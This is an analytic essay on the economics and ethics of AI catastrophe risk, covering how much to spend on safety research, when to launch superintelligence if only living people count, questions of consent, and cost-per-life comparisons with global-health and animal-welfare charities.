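No measurement can settle which price is right. The economist Li Gan (2026) writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, "Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard," where hazard means the chance of catastrophe per month. Gan therefore asks what a regulator can promise without knowing that productivity. A cap on monthly risk keeps the danger fixed, but could delay development by years if safety research turns out to be weak. Fixing how much computing power goes to safety keeps development on schedule, but the danger stays high if the research is weak. To promise both a cap and a deadline, the regulator needs to know the lowest productivity that safety research could have, which is easier to find than the exact figure but is still unknown.

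### Whether anyone could spend it well

Jones doesn't say how to spend $310 billion a year, which is about 3,000 times the 2024 estimate and would pay two million people $150,000 each. Growiec and Prettner cite a count of about 400 people working on AI alignment in 2022. In Jones's model, a dollar spent in the first year removes as much risk as a dollar spent in the tenth, so the model leaves out the time needed to train people. Money could be spent faster on computing power than on hiring, but safety researchers would still have to know how to use that computing power.

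The same reader of the forum post also fears that if a government spent $100 billion a year, the result could be worse than if it had spent nothing. Jones's model doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that spending never raises the risk and that at worst the money is wasted.

Joshua Gans is more pessimistic about research. He replied to Jones that the only known way to deal with the risk from a superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically, which he doesn't expect society to do. If he is right, spending on research would barely reduce the risk, and people would have to give up some of AI's output to be safer. But he offers no evidence that research can't work, and it may still be worth trying at a few billion dollars a year, even though nobody has proved it effective.

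*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) includes the objection that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm people, without considering its incentives to harm or help them. Jones does allow for a risk of zero in his simulations. A reader who finds the objection convincing should use a lower risk, and at Jones's prices the recommended spending soon falls to zero as the risk is lowered.

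### What counts as spending

The 4% of GDP that Americans "spent" on Covid was mostly lost output, and spending on AI safety could take the same form. Jones's model counts anything people give up for safety as spending, including research salaries, computing power and the benefits they lose when companies deploy AI more slowly. A government could therefore spend 1% of GDP on AI safety by slowing deployment, without paying any researchers.

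Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures the sacrifice made for safety by the AI services that customers lose. The scenario starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that rapid AI development without extra safety work has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts this to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months of development, or about two months' worth. If the starting risk is 25%, the same sacrifice cuts it to 14%. These reductions are very large for the services lost, but they depend on the assumed productivity of safety research, which Gan fitted to the same project's judgements.

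Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and using the revenue for safety research. The tax payments only move money from companies to the government. The cost to society is what the government buys with that money, plus the AI services that people lose because chips are more expensive. Counting both the tax revenue and the research budget as costs would count the same money twice.

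Jones favours government action partly because AI companies don't bear most of the risk they create. He told Gilson that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they slowed down together. Their voluntary commitments have a poor record. Gan notes that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. OpenAI has since dismantled the team that led the work.

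## What living people lose if advanced AI is delayed

If only living people count, the case for caution about AI can become a case for speed. A superintelligence might cure ageing and disease, and everyone who dies before it arrives misses that chance. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom raises this objection in his 2026 paper, where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with a fatal heart condition, who is also in danger without the operation. He answers the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by arguing that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

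The objection has little force against longtermists. Bostrom showed in 2003 that someone who counts future generations could favour very long delays if they lowered existential risk. In his 2026 paper, he counts only people alive today. He writes that he would not endorse that standpoint as the whole of ethics, and that his results do not on their own support any policy. But anyone who argues for AI safety without longtermism has to respond to those results.

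### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. With it, anti-ageing medicine gives them the 1,400 years assumed earlier. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it lengthens the average remaining life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk up to 97%. If AI would add only 20 years, the condition is (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk is 33%.

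His general formula also allows for better lives:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly chances of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after.

| Remaining life after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
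| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

These limits assume that a successful launch is certain to bring the medicine. If the chance is only 10%, as in the earlier calculations, survivors can expect 176 years and the highest acceptable risk falls to 77%. If the chance is 1%, they can expect about 54 years and the highest acceptable risk is 25%. In this model, even a small chance of much longer lives can therefore justify a large risk, which is a reason both to hurry and to distrust the model.

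### Waiting for safer systems

Developers could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom supposes that the risk of catastrophe falls by a constant percentage each year. If launch comes after *t* years, the average remaining life is

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies three things: the chance of surviving until the launch, the chance that it goes well, and the 1,400 years that follow. The starting risk is *p*₀, and *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls, about 10.5% for a yearly fall of 10%. The best time to launch is

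*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. This is the same as waiting until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The starting risk affects how long that takes, but not the level at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk reaches | Best delay from 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% | From 95% |
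|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The delays come from Bostrom's table, except for the 31.4 years, which the table lists as 14.3. A reader found the error by recalculating the table, and the formula also gives 31.4.

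The delays are so short because deaths during the wait nearly cancel the gain in safety. If the starting risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, waiting a year lowers it by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die each year in this model, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch today, so waiting also lowers the average chance of survival by about 2 points. The best delay is eight months, which raises the average remaining life from 1,120 years to just under 1,121.

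Long delays are best only when the starting risk is high and safety research makes steady but slow progress. If progress is very fast, the risk is soon low enough to launch the AI. If it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk only a little, and people die in the meantime. No measurement shows which row of the table describes the real world.

### A year's delay counted in lives

A simpler calculation compares numbers of deaths, without assuming that people would live 1,400 years. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the 8.2 billion alive. If advanced AI would end those deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

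Whether a delay passes this test depends on the starting risk. If the risk is 10%, the median answer in the latest survey of AI researchers, a one-year delay that removes a tenth of it lowers the risk by 1 percentage point and just passes. If the risk is 5%, the same delay lowers it by half a point and fails. The median superforecaster in 2022 put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Someone who accepts that figure and expects AI to end ordinary deaths should oppose a one-year delay even if it removed the entire risk.

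The break-even falls if the medicine might not work, but less than one might expect. If it has a 10% chance of working, each person who dies during the delay loses a tenth of 1,400 years, or 140 years, while each victim of a catastrophe loses 176 years. The break-even in life-years is then 0.6 percentage points, and with a 1% chance it is 0.2.

The calculation also shows that the timing model overestimates deaths during a short delay by a factor of more than three. The model gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, because that rate produces an average remaining life of 40 years. The real figure for the coming year is 0.76%, since most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now.

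With the corrected figure of 0.76% in the formula, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, it is best to wait until the risk reaches 6% instead of 19%. That takes about 11 years instead of eight months. The true best delay is probably a little shorter, because the death rate among today's people will rise as they age. A person who cares only about the living and accepts all of Bostrom's other assumptions can therefore still favour a delay of about a decade. If the risk starts at 5%, though, the best delay is still zero.

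### Discounting, better lives and the worse off

The case for speed depends on the prospect of centuries of extra life, so it weakens if those centuries count for less. Discounting future life by 1% a year lowers the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never from 97% to 69%, and discounting it by 3% lowers it to 44%. Bostrom also recalculates the best delay under several assumptions, keeping the 2.5% death rate. The table shows the results when the risk falls by 10% a year.

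| Assumptions | Best delay from 20% risk | Best delay from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount, and life after AI is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, but each extra year is worth less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The better life after AI would be, the shorter the best delay, but only up to a point. In the version with a 3% discount, waiting is still better while the risk from launching is above about 34%, however good life would become, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. Discounting can instead favor an earlier launch if life after AI would be far better than life now, because an impatient person wants that better life sooner.

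If each extra year of life is worth less than the last, the best launch dates in the table carry an 18% or 21% chance of killing everyone. People who would refuse to toss a coin for double their remaining life might still reject those odds. They may also be much more cautious than Bostrom's curve implies about a gamble that could kill their families too.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the risk of catastrophe is falling by 10% a year, a very old man with a 10% chance of dying each year gains from a launch as soon as the risk is below about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that the medicine would give her, so she has no selfish reason to hurry until she starts to age. Bostrom expects people who are old, ill or poor to prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

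Some moral views give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this weighting shortens the best delay, because the old and the sick have less to lose and less time to wait. He points out that people in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger.

Whether giving priority to the worse off favors launching AI sooner depends on what makes someone worse off. The old have priority if it is having few years left, but if it is having lived few years, the young do, and a longer delay looks better. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless one of them gets the only dose of a drug that would let them live to 50. It seems wrong to him that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim. But both people in his example would have the same total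 lifespan without the drug, whereas launching a dangerous AI risks a 10-year-old's chance of reaching 70 to help an 85-year-old who has already passed that age. Many people who give priority to the worse off would favor the child.

### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety researchers cannot yet study the system they are worried about. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system capable of superhuman work exists, when researchers can examine it directly and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, which starts at that point, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

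The first 16 months of a pause cut the risk roughly in half. The best pause lasts just those 16 months if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and under four months if it starts at 5%. Continuing through the slower period that follows, for a total of 6.3 years, is justified only if the risk starts at 80% or more.

Bostrom then lets society choose how quickly to build the system. He advises building it quickly and then taking time over safety, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a scenario where the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best plan if the risk starts at 20% is to build the system immediately and then spend 16 months on safety.

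This is the least secure of his conclusions. It relies on a burst of safety progress that nobody has observed at that stage, and on developers pausing once they have a finished superintelligence, even with rivals close behind. If they would not pause, rushing to build it sacrifices years of safety work without gaining a pause. The scenario also keeps the 2.5% death rate, which overstates how much people lose by waiting.

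Bostrom gives practical reasons to worry about early pauses. If a pause comes too soon, people might refuse a later one that would help more. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He finds it more attractive for the leading company to pause and use its lead to work on safety, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any current lead is only a few months.

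One reader of the paper replied that most of these describe pauses that fail, so they are weak objections to a pause that works. That is a fair defense of a perfectly enforced pause, but a government has to choose a measure before it knows whether it will work. If a five-year pause has an even chance of failing and leaving the risk unchanged, the expected reduction in risk is half as large, but people would still die because of any delay to the medicine.

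### Faster growth and the value of a life

AI could also make living people much richer, and a delay would cost them that income. Charles Jones weighed such gains against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner who wants to maximise society's well-being chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

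A simplified version of such a model shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year, and that a year of life is now worth six years' consumption, which is between the 4.5 and 11 from the economists' models discussed earlier. Running the AI for another year adds a tenth of a year's consumption to each later year of life, but it also brings an expected loss of 1% of the value of each of those years. The planner should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss is then also a tenth of a year's consumption.

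| Value of an extra dollar to someone with half as much money | How long to run the AI | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| Four times as high | 4.5 years | 57% | 4.4% |
| Eight times as high | 2.4 years | 27% | 2.4% |

As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If the value of an extra dollar falls slowly, they should keep accepting the risk from AI for 40 years of growth. If it falls faster, as assumed in the second row and in Jones's spending model, they should stop after less than five years.

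Longer lives change the result much more than wealth does. Under the second row's assumption, even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of only about 14%, because money can improve a year of life only so much. Extra years don't have diminishing value in this calculation, so an AI that doubled everyone's remaining life without making anyone richer would justify a risk of up to 50%. The two together would justify 57%. Bostrom similarly reports that Jones's planner tolerates a far greater total risk when AI also lowers mortality.

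People alive today therefore have a weak reason to risk their lives for faster growth alone. They have a strong reason to hurry only if AI would deliver better medicine.

### Whether the alternative is never

The 97% figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with a world that never builds superintelligence and never learns to slow ageing by other means. Few people who want a pause argue for that outcome. To Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who call for an indefinite global ban, seem to want superintelligence eventually. Several readers of his paper objected that narrower AI systems, ordinary medical research or efforts to raise human intelligence could lengthen lives in the meantime.

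Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing drugs would reduce what people lose by waiting. He models an extreme case in which the death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch. If the system is already finished, the starting risk is 50% and the discount rate is 1.5%, the best pause is then about 15 years. If the death rate doubled instead, because weaker AI systems had made the world more dangerous, the best pause from a starting risk of 20% would shrink from 16 months to under 7 months.

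He doubts that medicine will advance so quickly without superintelligence, since new drugs need long clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. One reader fairly complained that he never estimates how likely such an advance is over the next 20 to 40 years, though it could decide the question. But trials and distribution would also slow the medicine that a superintelligence invents. If they took ten years, many elderly people would die before the medicine reached them even if the superintelligence were launched tomorrow, and those people would have no medical reason to accept the risk.

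For someone who counts only the living, better medicine is also a way to reduce both the danger of dying from disease or ageing and the danger from unsafe AI. Money spent on ageing research saves lives directly and means fewer people die while waiting for safer AI.

### Children and the survival of humanity

People alive today care about more than how long they themselves live. In the forum discussion of Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit argued that adding up life-years leaves out ordinary people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end.

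Bostrom replies that concern for relatives roughly cancels out. A grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren may want an earlier one for her sake. He admits that concern for humanity's survival would need a separate analysis, which he has put off and may never write. That omission is serious because the wish to avoid extinction favors only caution.

One reader kept Bostrom's timing model but assumed that people would give up 10% of their expected remaining life for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. Average remaining life fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. Every delay in Bostrom's main table became at least four years. A small sacrifice allows a long delay because average remaining life barely changes around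 the best launch date.

Whether people would make that sacrifice is uncertain. Another reader pointed to falling birth rates and weak action on climate change as signs that concern for the distant future is shallow. He also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way. But people who do not find extinction uniquely bad may still strongly want to avoid it. The sacrifice would also be 10% of a 1,400-year life that few people expect to have.

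A different objection is that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on any slim hope of immortality. This is true to some degree, since under the now-or-never calculation even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 1,400-year life would be worth a 3% chance of killing everyone. A principle with that implication leaves out something living people care about.

### Consent

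Haggstrom's main complaint in *Full speed ahead!* is that nobody could refuse the launch of a superintelligence, whereas a patient who needs heart surgery can refuse it. He grants that the prospects for much longer lives look excellent if developers can build a superintelligence that does what people want. But he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone takes such a step, and he notes that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent.

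Haggstrom also doubts that people have the preferences the calculation assigns to them. He expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a thousand-year life, and that almost nobody would answer 95% or even 1%. Nobody seems to have surveyed people on this question. Even if people misjudge their own interests, deciding for them that they should run a large risk of death is a harsh form of paternalism.

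Bostrom answered a similar criticism from Kulveit by separating what would benefit people from who should decide. The distinction is sound, and it limits what his paper can show. A calculation that a launch would lengthen the average life is a reason to offer people the gamble, but it does not entitle a company to take it for them.

A footnote of Bostrom's allows the risk in his model to stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. One reader pointed out that, in the now-or-never calculation, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of a randomly chosen 97% while the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would call the second plan a monstrous crime. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only that life expectancy rises, not that the risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing a chosen group differently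 from letting technology advance. The 97% figure is therefore only about average life expectancy, which doesn't reflect what most people find objectionable.

The objection about consent also applies to delay. Someone with a terminal illness does not consent to a ten-year pause, and he may die because of it. A vote could settle what a country does, but it would not remove either group's loss. Bostrom worries in a footnote that if decision-makers are always healthy and not very old, each new group of them might find its own reasons to wait a little longer.

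### Outcomes worse than death and unequal benefits

The now-or-never calculation has only two outcomes after a launch, a long good life or immediate death. Several readers added a third, in which a few people or an AI system permanently control everyone else and treat them badly. Suppose this outcome means 1,400 years of misery, each as bad as a year of good life is good. Each percentage point of that risk is then as bad as two points of extinction risk, because it replaces a good future with an equally bad one. A one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered this risk by as little as 0.38 percentage points.

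Very bad futures would overturn the now-or-never result by themselves only if they were fairly likely. A 5% chance of such a future lowers the highest acceptable extinction risk from 97% to 87%. Bostrom also suggests that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, which favours an earlier launch. Nobody knows which correction is larger, but a person who fears centuries of suffering more than death has a selfish reason for caution that is left out when we only count deaths.

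The calculations also assume that everyone gets the medicine. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, the average remaining life of humanity would rise by about four hours, and everyone else would bear the risk while gaining nothing from an earlier launch. Wider access strengthens the case for launching early, so a company that wants people to accept the danger for the cure would have to credibly promise to share it. The argument about poor and elderly people also depends on such a promise, since they are the least likely to be able to pay.

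### Safety work that doesn't slow AI

The objection from delay applies only to measures that delay AI. A research grant or a better test that leaves the launch date unchanged does not take away anyone's chance of a cure. In the calculation with 1,400-year lives, cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years to the average remaining life if there is no delay, but only about 3 if AI is delayed by a year, because of the deaths during that year.

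Faster safety progress is also worth far more in the timing model than a well-chosen delay. Start from a 20% risk and launch at the best moment in each case:

| Yearly fall in risk from safety research | Delay | Risk at launch | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20% | 1,120 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% | 1,121 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% | 1,271 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% | 1,343 years |

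If AI risk falls by 50% a year instead of 10%, the average remaining life is 150 years longer. The best delay is also longer, because each year of waiting reduces the risk more, but at 90% the best delay is shorter again. A person who wants the benefits of AI soon therefore has a strong reason to pay for safety research now.

Testing can also raise expected well-being. In another of Bostrom's models, nobody knows whether the risk of a finished system is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. Researchers test the system each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, and a dangerous system is more likely to fail. In one scenario, the tests delay the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cut the average risk from 23% to 21%. In another, where safety research speeds up after the first 16 months, they bring the launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15%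 to 17%. Expected well-being rises by 3 to 4% in both. This gain depends on decision-makers launching when tests pass and holding back when they fail.

Some measures improve safety but also cause delay. In Li Gan's scenario, described earlier, customers lose about two months' worth of AI services. If that also postponed the cure by two months, the measure would have to cut the risk of death by about 0.13 percentage points to save lives on balance. The scenario's 24-point fall in the risk of losing control is far larger, though not every loss of control would kill people.

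A long moratorium is much harder to justify. At 0.76 percentage points a year, and ignoring population ageing, a 20-year ban would have to reduce the risk by about 15 percentage points if AI would otherwise have ended ordinary deaths at once. Someone who puts the risk at 50% could still support the ban, but someone who puts it at 10% could not, even if the ban made AI perfectly safe. Both have the same reason to support safety research that does not delay AI.

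## Whether AI risk is still the top priority without future generations

Even safety research that doesn't change when AI is launched uses money that could save lives in other ways. American regulators are willing to spend about $10 million to prevent a death, while the best health charities prevent one for about $5,000. A programme to reduce AI risk can easily be cost-effective by the regulators' standard and still save fewer lives per dollar than those charities.

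### The bars

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, puts the cost per life saved at about $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments that encourage Nigerian parents to vaccinate their babies, and $5,500 for bednets. The $4,500 used for bednets in the earlier calculations is therefore a little low, and $5,000 is a fair round figure for the four programmes.

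Health systems in rich countries use spending thresholds that fall between those of charities and regulators. NICE (2025) announced a higher limit of £25,000–£35,000 for a year of healthy life, and NICE (2026) confirmed in April that it had taken effect. For someone with 40 years left, that is £1–1.4 million, or about $1.3–1.9 million. The table shows how much a $1 billion programme would have to reduce extinction risk to meet each threshold.

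| Bar | Whose lives count | Lives that $1 billion must save | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US regulation, $10 million a life | 340 million Americans | 100 | 0.00003 points |
| British health service, $1.3 million to $1.9 million a life | 69 million Britons | 530 to 750 | 0.0008 to 0.0011 points |
| Best health charities, $5,000 a life | 8.2 billion people | 200,000 | 0.0024 points |

The charities save lives 2,000 times more cheaply than the American bar requires. But AI spending has to reduce risk only about 80 times as much per dollar to match the charities as to clear the American bar, because the comparison with malaria charities counts lives worldwide, not just American ones. Many estimates of what the money can do fall between the two bars. By Cotra's estimate, $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.0005 percentage points, and on Lewis's assumption it cuts the risk by 0.0001 points.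 Both clear the American bar but fall short of the charities' bar, by factors of about 5 and 24. Linch's estimates are higher, at 0.01 to 0.1 points, and beat the charities.

Comparing AI safety with global health on the basis of present lives requires an estimate of what AI safety work costs per life saved. Some people conclude without one that the case for AI safety fails if future generations are left out. One reader of the forum post about Jones's paper compared his figure of $10 million a life with GiveWell's $5,000 and reasoned that the same money would save orders of magnitude more lives through global health. But the $10 million is the most that Americans would pay to save a statistical life, and AI safety work could cost far less. Another reader pointed out that Jones was addressing policymakers, who use the value of a statistical life, and was not ranking charities.

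### Lifland's comparison

In 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland compared AI risk with other priorities, counting only people alive today. He did this because he suspected it was too convenient for people to reach the same priority whether they valued future people as much as present people or not at all.

| Cause | Cost per life saved | How Lifland got the figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 | $100 million a year for 30 years removes 1% of a 10% risk |
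| Animal welfare | $450 (human equivalent) | Ten times as effective as health charities |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 | $250 billion removes 1% of a 3% risk, with the result then cut about a hundredfold |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk of a war that kills 5 billion |
| Health charities | $4,500 | GiveWell's estimate at the time |

The AI figure is $3 billion divided by 8 million lives (8 billion × 1% × 10%), or $375 per life. The $3 billion is $100 million a year for 30 years. The annual amount came from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, and Lifland supplied the 30 years. He wasn't sure whether the 1% was a share of the risk or a percentage point. If it was a percentage point, the cost falls to about $38 per life.

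The nuclear figure is less consistent. Lifland meant to assume that money is equally effective against nuclear war and pandemics, but he cut the $250 billion only tenfold for nuclear war and about a hundredfold for pandemics. Cutting it a hundredfold for nuclear war too would lower the cost to $125 a life, making it the cheapest cause in the table. But his 40% covers nuclear wars of any size, while the 5 billion deaths assume a full-scale war. Using Ord's 5% for a full-scale war would raise the cost from $1,250 to $10,000 a life.

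A reader pointed out that Lifland's catastrophe estimates all cover a whole century, during which most people alive today will die of other causes. If the risk is spread evenly over 100 years and people have between 0 and 80 years left, as assumed earlier, an average of only 40% of people alive today would still be living when the catastrophe struck. The cost of saving a life through AI work then rises from $375 to about $940. Each person alive today would lose about 11 years on average instead of 40, so saving a life-year costs about $35, compared with $64 for bednets. AI work's twelvefold lead over bednets shrinks to less than twofold, though it grows again if most of the danger comes in the next couple of decades.

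Lifland concluded that work on existential risk is about as cost-effective as the alternatives, meaning within a factor of 10 to 100. Ranking it far above them may therefore require caring about future people. Otherwise, the ranking depends on disputed claims about how easily money can lower the risk and how much animals matter. The corrections above support his conclusion, since they can change the order of the table without counting future people.

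### Counting the next few generations

In 2023, Rethink Priorities tested a position between counting only living people and longtermism. Its analysis gives equal weight to everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years and none to anyone later. It covers twelve hypothetical $100 million projects to reduce existential risk, which differ in how likely they are to have any effect, how likely the effect is to be good, and how large it is.

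| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Average cut in risk per $1 billion | Healthy years gained per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.002 points | 13 |
| Scenario 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.016 points | 188 |
| Scenario 7 | 90% | 90% | 0.072 points | 844 |
| Scenario 9 | 20% | 55% | 0.069 points | 806 |
| Bednets | | | | 19 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low weight for hens | | | | 73 |
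| Cage-free campaigns, high weight for hens | | | | 1,132 |

A project is more than ten times as cost-effective as bednets if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.015 percentage points per $1 billion. The three most cautious projects are roughly as cost-effective as bednets, and the other plausible ones are about 10 to 40 times as cost-effective. Only projects that Rethink Priorities considers implausible are more than 100 times as cost-effective.

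The extra generations account for much of this advantage. By the table's figures, about 1.2 trillion years of life are at stake, while people alive today have about 328 billion left. Without the later generations, every project's benefit falls by a factor of 3.6. A project would then have to cut the risk by about 0.006 percentage points per $1 billion to match bednets, and by 0.06 to be ten times as cost-effective.

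Cage-free campaigns are harder for AI risk work to beat. They press companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and their value depends on the hen's "welfare range", the span between its best and worst possible experiences compared with a human's. Rethink Priorities' estimates average 0.29 for hens if hens are sentient. On that figure, $1 billion spent on AI risk would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.35 percentage points to do as much good for living people as the same money spent on cage-free campaigns would do for hens. That is more than three times the cut $1 billion would buy at the lowest cost in Linch's range. With a welfare range of 0.01 to 0.04, a cut of 0.022 percentage points is enough, which falls within Linch's range.

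Campaigns for farmed hens are a serious rival to work on AI risk if we count all the people and animals who will live whatever we do. The case for them is much weaker if we count only those alive now. Farmed chickens live from 40 days to two years, as a reader of Lifland's comparison noted, so nearly all the hens that a campaign helps will hatch after the donor gives the money. But few people would accept this narrower standard, because it would also ignore a baby born next year who dies of malaria.

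### The replies, and the dispute over 80,000 Hours

Scott Alexander, whose essay had prompted Lifland's comparison, doubted that the exercise could settle any real decision. A normal person choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages doesn't consult a table of healthy life-years. The effective altruism movement wasn't following such calculations either, since at the time it spent more on global health than on animals and AI combined. A philosopher who did follow them would face stranger questions. If animals count, for example, extinction could look less bad, or even good, because it would also end factory farming.

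Alexander then explained that he put extinction first because he thought it would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Lifland replied that if the argument depends heavily on this reason, people deciding whether to spend their careers on AI safety should hear it, and that leaving it out would be somewhat dishonest. Lifland is right, because Alexander appeals to readers by pointing to their own deaths but ranks causes partly on something he values beyond preventing deaths. That value needn't be longtermist, since people can want humanity to survive without weighing trillions of future lives.

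People raised the question again in 2025, when 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on advanced AI. A critic in the online discussion accepted that people can care about existential risk without longtermism, but thought that calling it the top priority "probably requires longtermism or something like it". The critic thought that campaigns against factory farming looked much more cost-effective in the near term, and that GiveWell's charities probably did too.

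A supporter of pausing AI replied that a few billion dollars might buy each extra year before superintelligence, at about $1 per healthy year of life. This is roughly right if extinction would otherwise be certain, because a year's delay would then give 8.2 billion people another year each. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the expected gain is a tenth as large, and a $3 billion campaign would cost about $4 per year of life, still far cheaper than bednets. If the campaign also has only a 1 in 20 chance of success, the cost rises to about $73 per year of life, slightly worse than bednets, without counting people who would die waiting for better medicine.

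Other supporters said that people don't need philosophy to want their children to live. That explains why the danger matters to ordinary people, but the critic had already agreed that it does. It doesn't settle the actual dispute, which was whether the next dollar or career does more good against AI risk than against malaria.

### How returns fall as spending grows

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, suggested to Lifland that the ranking could change as spending grows. He guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk is very cost-effective, but that the world will spend tens or even hundreds of billions over the next few decades. A donation today adds to the end of that total, where he expected each dollar to do 10 to 100 times less good than in the first billion. In his example, cutting the risk by one percentage point now might cost $10 billion and save lives 20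 times more cheaply than GiveWell's charities. Cutting it by another point might cost over $100 billion and be less than twice as cost-effective as those charities.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each doubling of the total ever spent on reducing AI risk removes 1% of the original risk, which is 0.1 percentage points if the risk was 10%. Doubling the total from $1 billion to $2 billion costs $1 billion. Doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion costs $100 billion and saves the same number of lives.

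| Total already spent | Cost per life from the next dollar, 10% risk | Cost per life from the next dollar, 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $85 | $850 |
| $10 billion | $850 | $8,500 |
| $100 billion | $8,500 | $85,000 |
| $500 billion | $42,000 | $420,000 |

Under this rule, AI safety is a better buy than the best health charities for about the first $59 billion if the risk is 10%, and for about the first $6 billion if it is 1%. So for a donor who counts only people alive today, AI risk is plausibly the top priority for the first few billion dollars of spending, but not for hundreds of billions.

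The claim that the American government should pay holds at much higher levels of spending. Counting only Americans makes saving each life about 24 times as expensive. Once spending reaches $500 billion, saving one more American life costs about $1 million if the risk is 10%, and about $10 million if it is 1%. The first figure is well below the regulators' threshold, and the second is about equal to it.

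Nobody has measured how returns fall in this field. Todd's best guess was that each doubling of spending does about as much as the last, perhaps with rising returns for the first $100 million. Lifland was less sure that the early money achieved so much. He thought the field might still lack a settled approach, so there might be no easy early gains, and he wasn't certain that past work beyond recruiting and training people had done more good than harm. If the early work achieved little, the next billion could achieve more than the last.

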